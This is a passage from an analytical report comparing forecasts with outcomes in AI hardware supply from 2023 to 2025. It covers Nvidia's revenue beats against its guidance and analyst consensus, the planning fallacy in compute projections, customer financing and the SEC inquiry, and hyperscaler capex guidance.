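# Upside surprises in AI hardware supply, 2023 to 2025, and what they mean for compute forecasts

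## What an upside surprise is and what it is measured against

An upside surprise is an outcome above a forecast recorded beforehand. AI hardware means the processors, memory, servers and buildings that companies use to train and run AI models. From 2023 to 2025, companies bought and made more of it than most published forecasts had predicted. In the best-known case, in May 2023, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI processors, forecast next-quarter sales far above what financial analysts expected.

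These surprises complicate careful forecasters' habit of discounting companies' plans. Data centers and new chips tend to finish late, so someone estimating at the start of 2023 how much AI computing power would be running at the end of 2025 had good reason to take the figure those plans implied and lower it, or push it back by some months. But if the plans kept turning out too small, lowering the figure may have made the estimate worse. Whether forecasters should still discount the plans depends on which forecasts failed, and on whether they were wrong about how much would arrive or when.

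### From a budget to a running chip

The chain starts with the capital expenditure (capex) budgets of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (here Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta). Capex is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The companies announce their plans on quarterly calls with investors and revise them on later calls, so outsiders usually learn of a decision within about three months. The spending itself appears in the accounts a few weeks after each quarter closes. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress put the expected capex of the top five hyperscalers, one more than the four counted here, at nearly $800 billion for 2026 and $1.3 trillion for 2027.

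Part of that budget becomes chip orders, which nobody publishes as a regular series. Nvidia occasionally gives a running total. In October 2025 it reported an expected $500 billion of orders for its Blackwell and Rubin chips across 2025 and 2026, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study of chip exports by the think tank IFP. A more regular indicator is the amount Nvidia has committed to pay its suppliers, which it discloses every quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that these commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026. By October 2026 they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which cites the company's filing. Outsiders see this figure weeks after the quarter ends, often well before the chips are made.

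Nvidia designs its processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC prints them on silicon wafers, then joins each one to its memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. According to IFP, TSMC has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity. TSMC publishes its revenue every month, so revenue is one of the quickest indicators in the chain, though the total includes phone chips as well as AI chips. The industry counts CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, and the figures come mostly from analysts and press reports. Nvidia has reportedly booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output.

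The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Three companies dominate its supply: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The research firm TrendForce says in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* that making HBM takes more than two quarters from the first wafer to the final package. Buyers therefore have to order early and mostly cannot cancel. News about HBM supply also comes before the memory itself. In October 2025, for example, SK Hynix said it had essentially sold out its capacity for 2026, although most of that memory did not yet exist.

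A finished AI chip needs a wafer, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of the three limits output, as IFP points out. Extra wafers yield no extra chips if the packaging lines are full. The scarcest input also limits how quickly a surprise in demand can become a surprise in output, because factories can't double production as quickly as customers can double their orders.

Processors then go into servers. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of these, and Nvidia often books its sale before the server is complete. Nvidia reports revenue soon after a quarter ends, as it did on November 17, 2026 for the quarter that ended on October 25. But given the lead times for memory, a good part of that revenue reflects orders customers placed two or more quarters earlier.

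Installed compute, meaning chips that are powered and running in a data center, is the last step and the most poorly reported. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, assumes that chips go live between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale, with a median of about one quarter. Few companies publish how much compute they have running. OpenAI is a partial exception, having disclosed 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

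Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the August 2026 call that customers now have to secure land, power and the building's shell before the chips, often two or three years ahead. The site and the chips therefore run on separate schedules, and a chip that leaves the factory on time can still wait months for electricity.

Nvidia's fiscal dates also need converting to calendar dates. Its fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2023 ended on January 29, 2023 (Nvidia, 2023), and fiscal 2024 on January 28, 2024 (Nvidia, 2024), so fiscal 2024 is roughly calendar 2023. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2023) shows that the first quarter of fiscal 2024 ended on April 30, 2023. Because the year always ends on a Sunday, Nvidia adds a fifty-third week every few years. The next one falls in the last quarter of fiscal 2027, for which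 the company forecast revenue of $130 billion. That is 12% more than the previous quarter's $115.8 billion, but it covers fourteen weeks. Adjusted to thirteen weeks, the forecast is about $121 billion, an increase of 4%.

### Why forecasters expect delay

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects ran late. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) attributes it to planners neglecting the record of similar cases. They estimate from what their own project requires, which Kahneman and Tversky called the internal approach. Planners would do better to take the external approach and estimate from how long similar projects usually last.

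The internal approach fails partly because a plan depends on several things all going right. A building opens on time only if the deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each of these is likely, but all of them together may not be. If a project has seven steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all seven do is 48%. Kahneman and Tversky also doubted the usual remedy of adding slack to the plan, because the adjusted figure tends to stay too close to the original.

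In the classic experiment, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students finishing honours theses at the University of Waterloo for a realistic completion date. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than 30% met their own date. When they imagined that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, they predicted 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished even by then. Yet students who predicted longer times tended to take longer (the correlation was 0.77). Their forecasts were informative but erred mostly in one direction, and a correction can reduce that kind of error.

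Power station repairs are somewhat closer to data center projects than theses are, and a 1970 study by Kidd, cited in both papers, found that engineers underestimated how long such repairs would take. *Backward planning* notes that later research has found the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. Large public works also run late (the Sydney Opera House was planned to open in 1963 and opened in 1973), but their promoters may quote optimistic dates on purpose to win approval, so the planning fallacy may explain only part of these delays.

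Outsiders can make the opposite error and be too pessimistic. In their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 other students to predict when somebody else would finish a computer assignment. These observers knew the deadline and the worker's own prediction. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days and the workers predicted 5.5, while the work actually took 6.8. The observers were too pessimistic by about as much as the workers were too optimistic. A forecaster who expects a company to fall short of its plan is in the observers' position and can be too pessimistic in the same way.

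The markdown itself is a schedule discount: a downward or later adjustment to a compute projection to allow for the planning fallacy. When a quantity grows fast, small delays matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, pushing a projection back by three months cuts its value on any given date to 74% of the original, and six months cuts it to 55%. (The same arithmetic, run in reverse, converts a surplus into months.)

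### Guidance, consensus and long-range projections

The outcome-to-forecast ratio is the outcome divided by the forecast. Any ratio above 1 is an upside surprise. A ratio of 1.25, for example, means the outcome was 25% higher than forecast. The ratio's strength as evidence depends on who made the forecast and how early they made it.

Guidance is a company's published forecast of its sales or spending. Nvidia's usually covers a single quarter and is issued about a month into that quarter. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia guided to $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, and took in $115.8 billion, or 1.07 times the midpoint. According to Huang, the company had never guided a year ahead until August 2026, so its sales from 2023 to 2025 can't be compared with its own forecasts from a year earlier. That August, it forecast growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028. Huang said this figure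 reflected what suppliers could deliver and that demand was much higher.

Consensus is the average of the forecasts that financial analysts publish. It isn't independent of the company's guidance, because analysts read the guidance before they settle on a number. For the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia had guided to $78 billion. Analysts expected $78.9 billion and the company reported $81.6 billion, according to Kim, in *An Interview with NVIDIA CFO Colette Kress*. The reported figure was 1.05 times guidance and 1.03 times consensus. Because the two forecasts were only about 1% apart, knowing that Nvidia beat consensus adds little to knowing that it beat guidance.

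A long-range projection of compute looks a year or more ahead, usually comes from a research group or an individual forecaster, and concerns computing power more than dollars. AI chips differ so much in speed that these projections need a common unit. This report uses the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure (1,979 trillion), then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the database's total passed 15 million in its January 2026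 release.

H100-equivalents are based on chips' rated speeds, and Epoch AI tries to count chips delivered, some of which are not yet running. The counts are also estimates, mostly with 90% intervals that span a factor of about two. Even for Nvidia, where the evidence is best, Epoch AI put Blackwell shipments through October 2025 at 2.54 million, while Huang's statements implied 3 million outside China. A ratio of 1.1 in H100-equivalents may therefore be measurement error, whereas the same ratio against dollar guidance comes from a company's accounts.

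One quarter can beat the first two kinds of forecast and miss the third. Take an invented chipmaker:

| Forecast | When made | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | One month into the quarter | $10 billion | $11 billion | 1.10 |
| Consensus | Just before the results | $10.5 billion | $11 billion | 1.05 |
| Long-range projection | Two years earlier | 1,000,000 H100-equivalents | 800,000 H100-equivalents | 0.80 |

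Growth had slowed in the two years before the quarter began. The company and the analysts knew that when they wrote their forecasts, but the research group could not have. A company can just as easily miss analysts' forecasts in a quarter that far exceeds every older projection. Beating guidance for many quarters in a row is therefore weak evidence about projections made years ahead.

### Errors of quantity and errors of date

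A forecast can also be wrong about a quantity, such as how much companies buy or make in total, or about a date, such as when a named project finishes. The planning fallacy is a claim about dates, and most of the upside surprises of 2023 to 2025 were about quantities, so they do not directly contradict it.

The two can hide each other. Suppose a forecaster expects one new data center to open each month from January. Companies instead build two for every one expected, but each opens three months late. At the end of March, the forecast is three and none have opened. At the end of June, the forecast and the actual count are both six. At the end of December, the forecast is twelve and eighteen have opened, a ratio of 1.5, even though all eighteen opened late.

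Something similar happened with Blackwell, the chip generation Nvidia began selling in late 2024. Several analysts told Fortune (2024) that production snags had delayed its release by at least a quarter, while Huang was assuring investors that demand would exceed supply for several more quarters. Blackwell still brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about a third of Nvidia's data-center revenue.

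## Nvidia's data-center revenue against guidance and analysts' forecasts

Nvidia's sales provide the clearest quarterly comparison of forecasts and outcomes in AI hardware. The most relevant figures are for its data-center division, which sells AI processors along with the networking equipment and complete systems built around them. The division brought in about 60% of Nvidia's revenue in early 2023 and 93% in the quarter to October 2026.

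### The report of May 2023

On May 24, 2023, Nvidia (2023) reported revenue of $7.19 billion for the quarter that ended on April 30. This was 13% less than a year earlier, largely because sales of gaming chips had fallen 38%. Mehta and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, gave the analysts' consensus as $6.52 billion for the whole company and $3.89 billion for data centers. Data-center revenue was $4.28 billion, so both figures were about 10% above the consensus.

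Nvidia's guidance for the next quarter is better remembered than its 10% beat. The company forecast revenue of $11 billion, plus or minus 2%, when the consensus was $7.15 billion. Its forecast implied 53% growth in three months, where analysts had predicted effectively none. The $3.85 billion gap was nearly as large as the data-center division's entire revenue in the quarter just ended. DIGITIMES quoted Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who called guidance so far above expectations unheard of in the sector.

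Kress told investors that demand for generative AI had let the company see data-center orders a few quarters further ahead, according to CRN's *Nvidia Stock Surges As Generative AI Frenzy Boosts Sales*. She added that Nvidia had bought substantially more supply for the second half of the year. Mehta and Nellis reported that analysts believed Nvidia had moved some manufacturing capacity from gaming chips, which were selling poorly, to data-center chips. Given the lead time for high-bandwidth memory, suppliers must have started on much of the July quarter's output before May. Part of the surprise therefore came from outsiders not yet knowing about orders that Nvidia had already seen.

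Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2023 was $13.51 billion, 1.23 times its new guidance and 1.89 times analysts' consensus forecast in May. Data-center revenue rose to $10.32 billion, about 2.4 times the previous quarter's.

By the time those results came out, analysts had revised their forecasts, adopting Nvidia's guidance almost unchanged. *Nvidia's already skyrocketing shares soar another 8% after a blowout forecast* (King, 2023) gives the August consensus as about $11 billion for the company and $7.98 billion for data centers. Comparing the July quarter only with this last consensus shows a 23% beat in total revenue, but leaves out the 89% error in the same analysts' forecasts three months earlier.

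### How the beats shrank

Nvidia's guidance covers total revenue. The table compares it with actual revenue for each quarter of fiscal 2024 to 2026, then gives data-center revenue and analysts' consensus forecast for it where known. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter ended | Guidance | Revenue | Ratio | Data-center revenue | Data-center consensus, where known | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
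| April 2023 | 6.5 | 7.19 | 1.11 | 4.28 | 3.89 | 1.10 |
| July 2023 | 11.0 | 13.51 | 1.23 | 10.32 | 7.98 | 1.29 |
| October 2023 | 16.0 | 18.12 | 1.13 | 14.51 | 12.97 | 1.12 |
| January 2024 | 20.0 | 22.10 | 1.11 | 18.4 | – | – |
| April 2024 | 24.0 | 26.04 | 1.09 | 22.6 | 21.2 | 1.07 |
| July 2024 | 28.0 | 30.04 | 1.07 | 26.3 | – | – |
| October 2024 | 32.5 | 35.08 | 1.08 | 30.8 | – | – |
| January 2025 | 37.5 | 39.33 | 1.05 | 35.6 | – | – |
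| April 2025 | 43.0 | 44.06 | 1.02 | 39.1 | – | – |
| July 2025 | 45.0 | 46.74 | 1.04 | 41.1 | – | – |
| October 2025 | 54.0 | 57.01 | 1.06 | 51.2 | – | – |
| January 2026 | 65.0 | 68.13 | 1.05 | 62.3 | – | – |

The largest beat came in the second quarter of the boom, and the beats then shrank in percentage terms for most of two years. Data-center revenue followed the same pattern. It beat consensus by 29% in the quarter to July 2023 and by 12% in the next quarter, for which Nvidia reported $14.51 billion against the consensus of $12.97 billion given by SiliconANGLE (2023). In the quarter to April 2024, it beat the $21.2 billion consensus that S&P Global (2024) cited from the data service Visible Alpha by 7%.

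Nvidia's data-center revenue appears to have fallen short of consensus by less than 1% in each of the reports of May and August 2025. Misses that small carry little information, because published consensus figures differ from one another by about as much. For the April 2024 quarter, *Nvidia shares jump 4% as the AI boom fuels another blockbuster quarter* (King, 2024) gave the data-center consensus as $21 billion, 1% below S&P Global's figure. Total revenue still exceeded guidance in both of the 2025 quarters, although US export limits had cut off some sales to China in spring 2025. The two reports show that by mid-2025 analysts had caught up with the division's growth, at least over a single quarter.

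The beats shrank much less in dollars than as a percentage of guidance. Nvidia exceeded its guidance by $2.5 billion in the quarter to July 2023 and by $3.1 billion in the quarter to January 2026, when revenue was five times as large. The percentages stopped falling in 2026. Revenue was 1.05 times guidance in the April quarter, 1.06 times in the July quarter ($96.2 billion against guidance of $91 billion), and 1.07 times in the October quarter.

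Four quarters allow a further comparison, with what analysts expected just before Nvidia issued its guidance:

| Quarter ended | Consensus just before guidance | Guidance ÷ that consensus | Revenue ÷ guidance | Revenue ÷ that consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $7.15 billion | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.89 |
| October 2023 | $12.5 billion | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.45 |
| July 2024 | $26.8 billion | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
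| July 2026 | $87 billion | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.11 |

Each total surprise is the product of two smaller ones, one when Nvidia issued its guidance and one when it reported the result. Both were very large in 2023. In the two later quarters, revenue was 11% or 12% above what analysts had expected before the guidance, and 6% or 7% above the guidance itself.

### Forecasts made a year or more ahead

Right after the May 2023 report, Morningstar, an investment research firm, raised its forecast for data-center revenue growth from 19% to 30% a year over five years. Its base was the division's revenue of $15 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023. Morningstar's earlier forecast that the division would double by fiscal 2027 confirms this base, since four years of 19% growth from $15 billion gives $30.1 billion. At 30% a year, revenue would reach $55.7 billion in fiscal 2028.

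Fiscal 2028 has not begun yet, but Nvidia's data-center revenue was already $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, which belongs to fiscal 2027. That is almost twice what the raised forecast of 30% annual growth implies for all of fiscal 2028, and two and a half times the $42.8 billion it implies for all of fiscal 2027. The old forecast of 19% growth implied $35.8 billion for fiscal 2028.

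Morningstar's forecasts fell further short the further ahead they looked. It expected $7.6 billion of data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2023, and actual revenue was 1.36 times that. It expected sales to stay near $7.6 billion a quarter for the rest of the year, which implies roughly $27 billion for fiscal 2024. Actual revenue was $47.5 billion, 1.75 times as much. For fiscal 2025 Morningstar expected $30 billion, double the base year, but the four quarters in the table add up to about $115 billion, 3.8 times the forecast. Morningstar saw that demand had jumped but treated the jump as a one-time increase.

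By May 2024, analysts had learned a good deal from the previous year's surprise. After Nvidia's report that month, the consensus forecast for its fiscal 2025 data-center revenue rose by $6.5 billion to $104.7 billion, according to S&P Global. Actual revenue was 10% higher than that, though one quarter's revenue was already known when analysts made the forecast. The consensus for fiscal 2026 rose from $130 billion to $144 billion, and actual revenue was about $194 billion, or 1.35 times the revised forecast.

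That forecast looked about 20 months ahead, as Morningstar's had for fiscal 2025. The ratio fell from 3.8 to 1.35 between the two, although Morningstar's forecast came from a single firm and the later one was an average of many. The individual forecasts for fiscal 2026, made in May 2024, ranged from $119.5 billion to $189.9 billion, which S&P Global took as a sign of serious debate about Nvidia's growth. Actual revenue slightly exceeded even the highest forecast.

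Forecasts of the whole AI-chip market were wrong in much the same way. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) compares old forecasts from the research firm Creative Strategies and others with what followed. A model from June 2023 put the market for AI computing chips at about $43 billion in 2023 and $125 billion in 2027, which is growth of 31% a year, close to Morningstar's rate. Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to April 2026 alone was $75.2 billion, or 60% of the model's market forecast for all of 2027. The October quarter reached 86%.

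These percentages compare figures that differ in scope, which both exaggerates and understates the model's error. The comparison exaggerates the error because Nvidia's figure includes networking and complete systems, while the model's forecast covered only chips. It understates the error because the forecast covered every seller, including makers of custom chips, which were forecast to take up to 30% of cloud companies' spending on AI chips. Nvidia's figure covers one company, and only a quarter rather than a full year. Even if half of Nvidia's data-center revenue came from something other than AI chips, which is surely too high a share, the rest would total $215 billion over four quarters at the October 2026 level.

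Bajarin also compares the $125 billion with a newer model's figure for 2027, which the article gives as $720 billion in its summary and $770 billion further down. Both are about six times the $125 billion. But as Bajarin points out, a revised forecast only shows that a forecaster has changed their mind. Revenue already booked is better evidence, because the 2027 result may still fall well short of the new forecast.

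An earlier forecast, from March 2023, shows why some analysts' estimates were so low. It assumed that companies would build 40 to 60 large AI models over the next 12 to 24 months, estimated the processors each would need, and arrived at $10 billion to $15 billion of extra sales. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose by more than $32 billion in fiscal 2024. The method counted the chips needed to train models but left out most of those needed to run them for users (inference), and demand for inference grew as the models became useful and cheaper to run. Bajarin also says that forecasters underestimated prices, so some of the extra revenue came from higher prices than expected rather than from more chips.

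A retrospective on upside surprises selects forecasts that were too low, so its examples can't show how common such errors were. Some of the forecasts it covers did better. A January 2024 model of the whole semiconductor market was 2.3% too high for 2024 and 10.8% too low for 2025. Surveys of companies' own use of AI produced forecasts that were too high. In one, technology chiefs expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024, but a later survey found that 30% had AI in production. Forecasters underestimated chip sales during the same boom, so optimism about AI in general evidently didn't predict how many chips companies would buy.

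### Guidance set low enough to beat

Managers have good reason to issue guidance they can beat, because investors dislike a miss and a modest forecast makes one less likely. Analysts may cooperate because they rely on managers for information.

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) found in *The Walk-Down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* that analysts' early forecasts of a company's profit tend to be too high, then fall as the results approach until the company can beat them. The pattern was strongest when the company or its insiders sold shares after the announcement. The study covered profits, but managers have much the same reason to want sales forecasts they can beat.

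Nvidia's record strongly suggests that it builds a cushion into its guidance. It beat the midpoint of its guidance in all twelve quarters of the table. If the quarters were independent and each equally likely to land above or below the midpoint, the chance of that would be 1 in 4,096. They were not independent, since a boom that surprises a company once may well do so again, so the run is less remarkable than that figure suggests. But revenue also finished above the top of Nvidia's 2% range every time. The smallest margin was about $0.2 billion, in the April 2025 quarter. Given this record, a reader has good reason not to treat the range as an honest statement of uncertainty.

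Investors had noticed that Nvidia regularly beat its guidance. In May 2026 the company guided to $91 billion for the July quarter, when the average estimate was $87 billion and the highest was $96 billion. The shares slipped, and King (2026), in *Nvidia gets tepid reaction to forecast, boosts investor rewards*, wrote that the outlook had disappointed investors used to much larger surprises. Revenue came to $96.2 billion, almost exactly the highest estimate, but by then a 5% or 6% beat of guidance was hardly a surprise. Investors evidently add something to the guidance, and the published consensus lags behind what they really expect.

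The walk-down, however, can't explain 2023. It requires early forecasts that are too high and that fall before the results. Forecasts for Nvidia started too low and rose, and the company itself pushed them up. A management that wanted an easy target in May 2023 could have guided to $8 billion, collected praise for exceeding the consensus of $7.15 billion, and then beaten its own number by 69%. It guided to $11 billion instead. The same goes for August 2023, when it guided 28% above consensus. (Nvidia's board also approved another $25 billion of share buybacks that month, so the company itself was not preparing to sell shares. That leaves insiders' own sales as a possible motive.)

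Calmer quarters give an estimate of how much Nvidia's revenue exceeds guidance simply because the guidance is cautious. From April 2024 to October 2026, revenue was between 2% and 9% above guidance. Even if we allow 9% for caution in every quarter, revenue beat guidance by a further 13% in the July 2023 quarter and by about 4% in the October 2023 quarter. January 2024 is too close to call. For every quarter after that, a forecaster need not assume that anything unexpected happened between the guidance and the result.

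Nvidia published no guidance for analysts to follow when they forecast further ahead, as Morningstar did for fiscal 2025 and the June 2023 model did for 2027. Managers could in principle have talked down the forecasts that analysts made in May 2024 for fiscal 2026, but they seem to have talked them up. Huang had promised a strong start for Blackwell, and S&P Global attributes the rise in the estimates to his optimism. Low guidance can therefore account for most of the quarterly beats since 2024, but for little of the error at horizons of a year or more. Those longer-range errors would have misled someone projecting compute.

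### Customer financing and the accounting inquiry

These comparisons assume that Nvidia's reported revenue is accurate, which came into question in November 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on November 17 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, was conducting a civil investigation of the company, in part to see whether its disclosures had misled investors. Three days later Reuters reported that SEC enforcement staff were examining potential accounting issues, and Nvidia's shares fell 14%. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) summarizes the newspapers' reporting. Neither Reuters nor The New York Times could identify the accounting issues. One of the Times's sources said the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges.

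The press has connected the inquiry with two matters, and nobody has confirmed either connection.

In 2025, Nvidia began breaking down its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. Singapore, until then one of its largest listed markets, dropped out of the breakdown. The change drew attention because US authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore customer, over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully. According to AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), it is unclear whether the SEC's inquiry is related to the change.

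If chips billed to Singapore are running in China, as some suspect, estimates of how much compute each country has will need correcting. Estimates of the world total will not, because TSMC made the chips and Nvidia sold them wherever they are running.

Nvidia has also invested in AI startups and in smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips, and has helped them borrow. They spend much of the money on Nvidia's products. *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe* (Estrada, 2026) cites Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, who argues that this circular flow makes it harder to tell how much customers would buy without the help. According to press reports that Estrada cites, Kress raised concerns inside the company in spring 2026 about how it selected borrowers and valued the guarantees. On the November earnings call, she promised to be selective about future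 support.

The largest single commitment came in August 2026, when Nvidia announced a guarantee of up to $105 billion behind a campus in Ohio intended for OpenAI. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Kress later explained that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Nvidia's guarantees total at most $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under them by October 25, and its exposure will grow gradually as the projects are built.

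Nvidia's guarantee of leases for the Ohio campus has a ceiling of $118 billion, which is more than its data-center revenue in the October 2026 quarter. The two amounts aren't comparable, because Nvidia pays under the guarantee only if another party fails to. The guarantee may well bring Nvidia sales in 2027 and later, but it can't have produced the surprises of 2023 to 2025 because it didn't exist then.

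Nvidia's investments in customers go back further, so some of the earlier revenue may have depended on that money. But the largest buyers then were big enough to pay for chips out of their own profits. SiliconANGLE reported that cloud providers such as Amazon and Google accounted for more than half of data-center revenue in the October 2023 quarter, and King put the hyperscalers' share at about 45% in April 2024.

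Between a quarter and a half of the revenue would have to be artificial for the surprises to disappear. For fiscal 2026, removing about $50 billion, or a quarter of the division's sales, would bring the outcome down to the May 2024 consensus. For the July 2023 quarter, matching the consensus from that May would mean removing 47% of the whole company's revenue. For the quarter ending in October 2026, nearly half would have to be removed to match what Morningstar's growth rate implies for all of fiscal 2028.

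A rough estimate of the startups' share of revenue can be compared with these thresholds. EconoTimes reports that Kress estimates the major frontier AI labs will provide about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2026. If that share was the same in every quarter, and none of the labs would have bought anything without Nvidia's support, data-center revenue for the October quarter would fall from $107.6 billion to about $91 billion, still 79% more than a year earlier. The true exposure could be higher, because the estimate leaves out the smaller cloud companies, some of which Nvidia has also supported. It could also be lower, because some of the labs would surely have found the money elsewhere.

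Financing also affects demand and supply differently. A chip bought with a loan that Nvidia guaranteed performs the same calculations as one that Microsoft bought with cash, so revenue remains a usable sign of how much hardware Nvidia delivered. Revenue would overstate deliveries if Nvidia had invented sales. None of these press accounts alleges that, but nobody outside the inquiry can rule it out while its subject is unknown.

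Subsidized demand does make past sales a weaker guide to future ones. If some customers bought only because Nvidia backed them financially, growth depends on whether Nvidia keeps doing so and whether lenders accept its terms. Banks have already shown some reluctance. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) found that banks and other investors valued the chips and the infrastructure around them at less than Nvidia did. A forecaster who extends the 2023 to 2025 record into 2027 should allow for this and give more weight to orders from buyers who can pay without Nvidia's backing.

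## How the largest cloud companies kept raising their spending plans

The buyers best able to pay for chips without Nvidia's backing are the four hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta. In 2024 and 2025 they spent far more than analysts had expected. Meta, whose guidance is the easiest to follow, also spent well over its own initial guidance. In 2023, by contrast, the four companies' total spending barely changed, and Meta cut its plans just as Nvidia's sales began to rise sharply.

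### How a company sets its capex guidance

Meta gives a range for the new year's capex in late January or early February, when it reports results for the year just ended. It updates the range in April, July and October and reports actual capex the following January. In some years it has also given an early range the autumn before. The other three companies report on a similar schedule but don't always give a dollar figure for the whole year.

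Capex guidance is a company's forecast of its own spending, whereas Nvidia's sales guidance is a forecast of what its customers will buy. If Meta spends more in a year than its guidance range, it may have decided to buy more, paid higher prices or received equipment sooner than expected. Only in the first case had it planned to buy too little.

Adding the four companies' figures together requires care, partly because the companies treat leases differently. A finance lease is a long lease that accountants treat much like a purchase on credit, and Microsoft counts new ones as capex. For the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, and paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. Meta counts only the principal it repays on finance leases, which made up $2.5 billion of its $72.2 billion of capex in 2025. Amazon's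 guidance is for cash capex.

Some data centers built for a hyperscaler hardly appear in its capex. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' spending, Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying to lease the sites in 2028 and 2029. That leaves others to pay about $33 billion of the cost. *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (Goldman Sachs, 2026) warns that analysts can also count one asset twice if one company reports a finance lease and another reports buying the same hardware.

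Microsoft's fiscal year, which runs from July to June, is a further complication. The $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on data centers in fiscal 2025 covered the second half of calendar 2024 and the first half of 2025. Reporters don't always specify whether they mean the fiscal or calendar year. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026) put Microsoft's capex at $190 billion "this year" in April 2026, while Fitzgerald gives the company's July guidance for 2026 as $175 billion. The two figures may well cover different twelve-month periods.

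Not all capex is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter of 2026. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centers. Meta said in January 2025 that most of the year's capex would go to its core business, but that business also relies on AI, so the two categories overlap. Goldman Sachs treats all capex above the 2022 level as AI spending because its analysts believe nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI.

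### Flat budgets in 2023

According to the investment company Vanguard, hyperscaler capex fell 3%, from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023. Nvidia's data-center revenue tripled over almost the same period.

Meta's spending fell by more than the group's. Late in 2022 it had planned capex of $34 billion to $37 billion for 2023. On February 1, Meta (2023) lowered the range to $30 billion to $33 billion, because it was switching to a cheaper data-center design that could handle both AI and other work. It had already cancelled several data-center projects and taken a charge of $1.34 billion for abandoned assets. Meta lowered the range twice more during the year and ended up spending $28.1 billion, 12% less than in 2022.

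Nvidia could still sell far more chips because the hyperscalers shifted their budgets towards AI servers. A small shift was enough. Cloud providers accounted for roughly half of Nvidia's data-center revenue in late 2023. If they also accounted for half of the year's $32 billion increase, and the hyperscalers made all of those purchases, the increase would have taken about a tenth of the hyperscalers' $154 billion. They could free up that much by delaying buildings and buying fewer ordinary servers. The rest of Nvidia's increase came from other customers, such as AI startups and smaller cloud companies.

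The evidence for this shift is partly circumstantial. In its release, Meta mentioned the new design and the lower construction spending but did not say that it had moved the savings into AI chips. The sales and budget figures are stronger evidence. Nvidia's data-center sales tripled in a year when the budgets of the hyperscalers, who were among its largest customers, did not grow, so the hyperscalers must have spent less on something else.

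A forecaster who had used total capex to predict chip purchases would have missed the 2023 boom. Goldman Sachs's rule of counting only spending above the 2022 level as AI spending has the same weakness for that year, since on Vanguard's figures it would put the hyperscalers' AI spending at zero or less. The rule works better for later years because once a company has shifted most of its budget to AI, it has to raise the total to buy more chips.

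### From first guidance to outcome in 2024 and 2025

The table tracks Meta's guidance for each year, in billions of dollars. All outcomes use the same definition of capex, and the last column shows each outcome divided by the midpoint of that year's first guidance range.

| Year | Range the autumn before | First range of the year | Selected later ranges | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
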